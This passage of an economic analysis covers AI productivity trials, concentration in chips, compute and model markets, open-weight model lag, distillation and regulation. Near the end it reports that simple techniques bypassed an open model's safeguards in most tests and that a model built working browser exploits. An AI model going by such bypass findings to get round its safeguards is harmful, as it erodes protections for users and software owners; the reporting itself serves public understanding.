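Models also change faster than the research on them. The Copilot trial appeared in May 2025 but used models from 2023 and 2024, and far better ones have come out since. A stronger model might suggest its own uses and make examples unnecessary. It might also produce so much work that checking that work becomes the main constraint.

### Dividing the gap between access and benefit

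In the Copilot trial, access alone saved licence holders an average of 1.3 hours. That is about 36 percent of a rough upper limit of 3.6 hours, the average if all of them had become regular users and saved that much. Training and better management could have added at most the other 2.3 hours, and probably less, because some people who ignored Copilot had little use for it.

Among the start-ups, firms without the examples earned 53 percent as much as those with them. On that estimate, knowledge and encouragement account for the remaining 47 percent, but the trial cannot separate the two. In METR's latest pilot, 3.6 of the eight hours that the older model's users needed, or 45 percent, were due to their weaker model.

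| Trial | Missing access | Missing knowledge | Organisation | Model weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2023–24 | 36% of the possible email saving | Part of the other 64% | Probably why meetings didn't change | Not tested |
| Kenyan businesses, 2023 | Little on average | Most, through the choice of advice | Not tested | Possibly some |
| Start-ups, 2025 | None | 47% of revenue, with encouragement | Small in new firms | Not tested |
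| METR, early 2025 | None | Some, as developers were still learning the tools | Little | Most |
| METR, November 2026 | None | Not tested | None | 45% of working time |

These percentages measure different things, so they cannot be combined into a single account of what holds AI back. They suggest that access matters least once a tool is cheap and easy to install, and that knowledge matters most where people have many uses to choose from. The relative importance of organisational barriers and model weaknesses is the least certain, because only the Copilot trial took place inside established companies, and it tested only one tool.

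A better experiment would randomly assign whole departments of large companies to use an older or a newer model, with or without help redesigning their work. If the newer model raised output just as much without the help, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong that better models leave organisational bottlenecks in place. If it raised output only in departments that got help, faster progress in AI would do little for firms that don't reorganise.

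## Measurements of who supplies AI

The companies and programmers in these trials mostly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both rent nearly all of their computing power. The two companies that appear to control AI therefore depend on others, so concentration has to be measured separately at each layer, from chips to applications.

### Chips and their owners

Nvidia's chips provide more than half of the world's AI computing power, so its share alone adds at least 2,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced AI chips sold outside China, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design.

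Nvidia's strongest rivals are its own customers. Its four or five largest buyers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and most of them now design chips too, with Google the furthest along. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google owns about 25 percent of all AI compute sold since 2022, three quarters of it on its own chips, called TPUs. The TPUs Google owns therefore make up about 19 percent of the total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom, which produces TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026.

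Ownership of the chips is less concentrated than their design. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) puts Microsoft's compute at the equivalent of just under 3.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, Amazon's at 2.5 million, Meta's at 2.25 million and Oracle's at just over 1 million. If Google has 25 percent and these four split the other 46 percent in those proportions, Microsoft has about 17 percent, Amazon 12, Meta 11 and Oracle 5. The five then contribute about 1,200 points to the concentration index. If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the remaining 29 percent of compute adds at most 150 points, so the total is well below the American threshold of 1,800.

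The index is probably rising. The five companies' joint share was 63 percent in early 2024, and if their relative sizes were the same then, they contributed only about 950 points to the index. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of AI compute, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes that share as falling. The estimate of China's share leaves out smuggled chips, so the true figure is higher.

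Spending plans suggest that the largest owners will keep their lead. Their capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. New AI capacity doubles every nine months, so if a company buys the same number of chips each quarter, its share of new capacity halves in that time.

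### Who uses the compute

Owning chips is different from using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | Median estimate, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
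| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These differences are modest by the standards of the scaling laws, in which each step in performance takes ten times as much compute. OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, so compute alone wouldn't have put it far ahead of the other four.

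Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute is 10 to 15 percent, and that the top five developers' combined share is probably less than half. Much of the rest runs advertising systems and cloud services, so a challenger with enough money can still rent chips. That may not last, because the leading developers' use of compute is growing faster than the world's supply.

### Sales of models and applications

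The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated each supplier's share of companies' language model use. The market stayed highly concentrated as the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI had 50 percent at the end of 2023, which alone adds 2,500 points to the index. By mid-2025 Anthropic had 32 percent, OpenAI 25, Google 20 and Meta 9, for an index of about 2,100. Menlo's later figures for 2025, as Aigazine reports them, were 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 for OpenAI, 21 for Google and 8 for Meta, for an index of about 2,800.

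Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which its survey ranked first. A survey by a16z (Andreessen Horowitz), which has invested in OpenAI, ranked OpenAI first, with about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models. Because of these investments, neither survey is good evidence of who led. Both still show a highly concentrated market, since a 56 percent share alone adds more than 3,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

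Both surveys are old for a market that has grown so much. Menlo put all business spending on generative AI at $37 billion in 2025, less than half of Anthropic's annualised revenue by October 2026. But many companies probably still use both OpenAI and Anthropic. In a panel of about 1,000 companies in the a16z report, around 85 percent used OpenAI and 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least 40 percent used both. A supplier with a large share has less power over customers who already have an account with its rival.

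The supply of AI looks more open when measured by the amount of text processed instead of by revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI was handling for software developers at the end of March. Open models are much cheaper per token, so they can process a lot of the world's AI text while earning little of the revenue.

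Applications are the least concentrated layer, though no one has published the market shares needed to calculate a concentration index. Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least ten AI products with annual revenue above $1 billion and 50 above $100 million, and found that applications accounted for more than half of business spending on AI. The largest products were the model services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which the makers of many of the other products have to buy.

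### The gap between the leading companies

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169, and Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. This gave Anthropic a five-point lead, roughly what the best models gained in two or three months of 2026.

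Meta is further behind, despite having the fourth-largest supply of compute. In November, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its index and Fable 5.2 at 65. Three companies are at the frontier and a fourth is trying to get there, which is close to what Amodei predicted.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag of an open-weight model is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and the open-weight model matching it. The most discussed case is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, promising to release the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) and cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. According to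 Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027.

Kimi K3 did less well on harder tests. It solved only about 39 percent of the most difficult problems in the FrontierMath test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to attack 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

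Estimates of the lag therefore depend on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and Epoch AI use broad collections of tests. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, runs its own tests, as does the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Open models | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
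| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General ability | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | General ability | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June | General ability | 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Raschka's figures give the lag on the day the weights came out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If a new open model arrived every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, customers would be using a model that was 114 days behind on average.

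Public tests also make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

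It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that, in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began it. Most recently, they took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5. AISI also found a narrower gap in cybersecurity than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in 2026. The safest reading is that good open models have stayed two to ten months behind for two years, while the frontier has moved faster. The blogger TheZvi makes a similar point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that each month now contains more progress.

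### The falling price of a given ability

AISI's tests give an unusually clean price comparison because they use tasks that both an older closed model and a newer open one always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, or 60 percent less. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, or 98 percent less. The saving is probably smaller on harder work, because tasks that a model always solves are easy for it.

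Closed models can be cheap too. In November 2026 Meta added Muse Ember to its lineup. It scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis index, eight points below Muse Wonder, and cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Meta can afford low prices because it earns its money from advertising. Customers benefit, but the market isn't much more dispersed if the cheapest models come from one of the five largest owners of compute.

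Prices for top models have held up better. In July 2026, list prices for a million output tokens ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). PitchBook's explanation is that buyers care about the cost of a finished task. A model priced at a tenth as much that fails nine times in ten costs the same per success as one that always succeeds, even before counting the expense of finding the failures.

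Even so, there are signs of pressure on prices. Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens in July, and its successor, Opus 5.5, costs $20. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that in September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader and cost 60 percent as much. So far, customers are paying a premium for a model only while it is the best available.

### Distillation

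On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and others of collecting millions of exchanges with its models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using their models to build a competitor.

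People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains, though few doubt that some took place. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique.

If compute were all that mattered, a developer with a tenth of the leader's supply would be about two years behind, but the best Chinese models are a few months behind, so something else has clearly made up for a shortage of chips. Distillation, which means training a model to copy another model's answers, is an obvious candidate. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer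 Z.ai, was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. TheZvi judged Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought it was closer to the frontier in the later stages of training, where distillation helps most, than in the basic ones.

Amazon owns roughly 12 percent of the world's AI compute, yet Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December, was 175 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind. Part of the reason may be that an American company can't easily ignore its suppliers' terms. But Moonshot may also have better researchers, and Kimi beat every American model at front-end coding, which a pure copy would not have done. Smuggled chips and published research must account for some of the rest of the gap.

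We would have better evidence if American developers managed to block distillation, so that Chinese developers could no longer train on American models' answers. If Chinese models then fell from three months behind to a year behind, the American official would have been right.

### Models that exist and models on sale

All these lags are between models that the public can use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model could also build complete attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their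 tests. Holding back Mythos Preview had given defenders only some months to prepare.

Governments have restricted models too. Fortune reports that the US government at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, in addition to the temporary export controls on Mythos and Fable.

The lag between developers can be larger than the lag between their public models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before the public could use Fable 5. If Anthropic held Fable 5.1 back for as long, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready, then Moonshot was 178 days behind Anthropic, although the public releases were 64 days apart. OpenAI had already held GPT-4 back for 218 days after training, but such a delay matters more when a developer can use the model during those months to build the next one.

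In November 2026 Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

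The usual measurements would be misleading if the leading developers kept their best models for internal use. Suppose open models are four months behind, and in January the leaders stop releasing new models but keep improving them privately. By May, open models score as high as anything on sale, prices collapse, and the market looks competitive. But the leaders' private models are still at least four months ahead, and probably more, because nobody outside can distil them.

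Most firms would hardly notice at first, since they use little of what today's models can do. But a few hundred people at two or three companies would control who benefits from the best AI, and outsiders would have no market price or test score to judge how good it was.

### The July letter

Kimi K3 led some American officials to consider restricting Chinese open models. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter in reply, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates "single points of failure", and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open models. They also defend distillation as a legitimate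 technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

Most of the letter's signatories would profit from cheap models, as the theory of complementary assets predicts. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers, and Y Combinator's start-ups buy AI to build products. Even if models were free, Nvidia and the cloud companies would still be paid for every answer. The letter is therefore weak evidence that open weights would disperse control.

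It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed, because they sell closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that both signed late, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed. Both also publish some open models, and they gave up little by signing.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but he disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The evidence so far is mixed. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI's researchers got GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000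 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supports open models, reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and declined it.

### Rules that could push either way

Mandatory safety tests could concentrate supply or disperse it, depending on what they require and whom they cover. Amodei's proposal exempts weaker models, so start-ups would not have to pay for testing. But if regulators demanded safeguards that users can't remove, hardly any powerful open-weight model could pass, and customers would be left with the closed suppliers. If the tests applied only to American companies, they would disperse supply instead. For example, three more months of testing for Fable 5.1 would have let Kimi K3.1 Pro come out first. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which requires China's agreement.

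Chip export controls may affect concentration differently in the short and long run. Supporters say that China can't overtake the United States without American chips, and that an authoritarian government with the best AI would be the worst form of concentration. But Chinese developers supply most of the open models near the frontier, so holding them back also removes the main competitor to closed models everywhere else. Nvidia has long argued that the controls push Chinese buyers towards Huawei. If Huawei eventually sold good chips abroad, the controls would have reduced concentration in chips, the most concentrated layer of AI. Controls on models have a more immediate drawback, because a foreign bank that loses access to an American model overnight has a strong reason to keep a copy of an open Chinese model such as Kimi.

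Antitrust law normally limits concentration by blocking mergers and exclusive deals, but in AI it may also stop competitors from agreeing to be careful. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was already an illegal agreement. The subscribers have a point, because an agreement to release models more slowly is hard to distinguish from an agreement to keep prices high. But if the leading companies slowed down together, others would have time to catch up. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators, which seems sensible while nobody knows which effect would be larger.

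### Comparison with earlier software markets

AI applications look most like past business software, with many suppliers, low entry costs and a few very large products. But their makers are more exposed than Slack was, because the companies that sell them models also compete with them.

The market for models resembles the early years of the spreadsheet, when each new kind of computer brought a new market leader. Those changes took years, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era identified by Cloutier and colleagues. Many customers already pay both companies. Nothing yet locks customers in as Office did, but agents that hold information about a company's records and procedures might.

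Unsurprisingly, ownership of compute is following the pattern of the cloud market, since most of the companies are the same. A few rich firms hold most of the capacity, though none has a majority, and their combined share is slowly rising. The concentration index doesn't account for links between layers. Google, for example, is active in every layer and rents computers to Anthropic, so its share of any one market understates its influence.

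Chips have no good parallel in software because a new chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, while a small team could write a rival spreadsheet program. Even free models need chips to run.

AI also differs from earlier software in that developers already use models their customers can't buy. A bakery that bought Excel in 1995 got the same program that Microsoft's own accountants used. The gap between AI developers and their customers will grow if the staff who favor internal-only use prevail.
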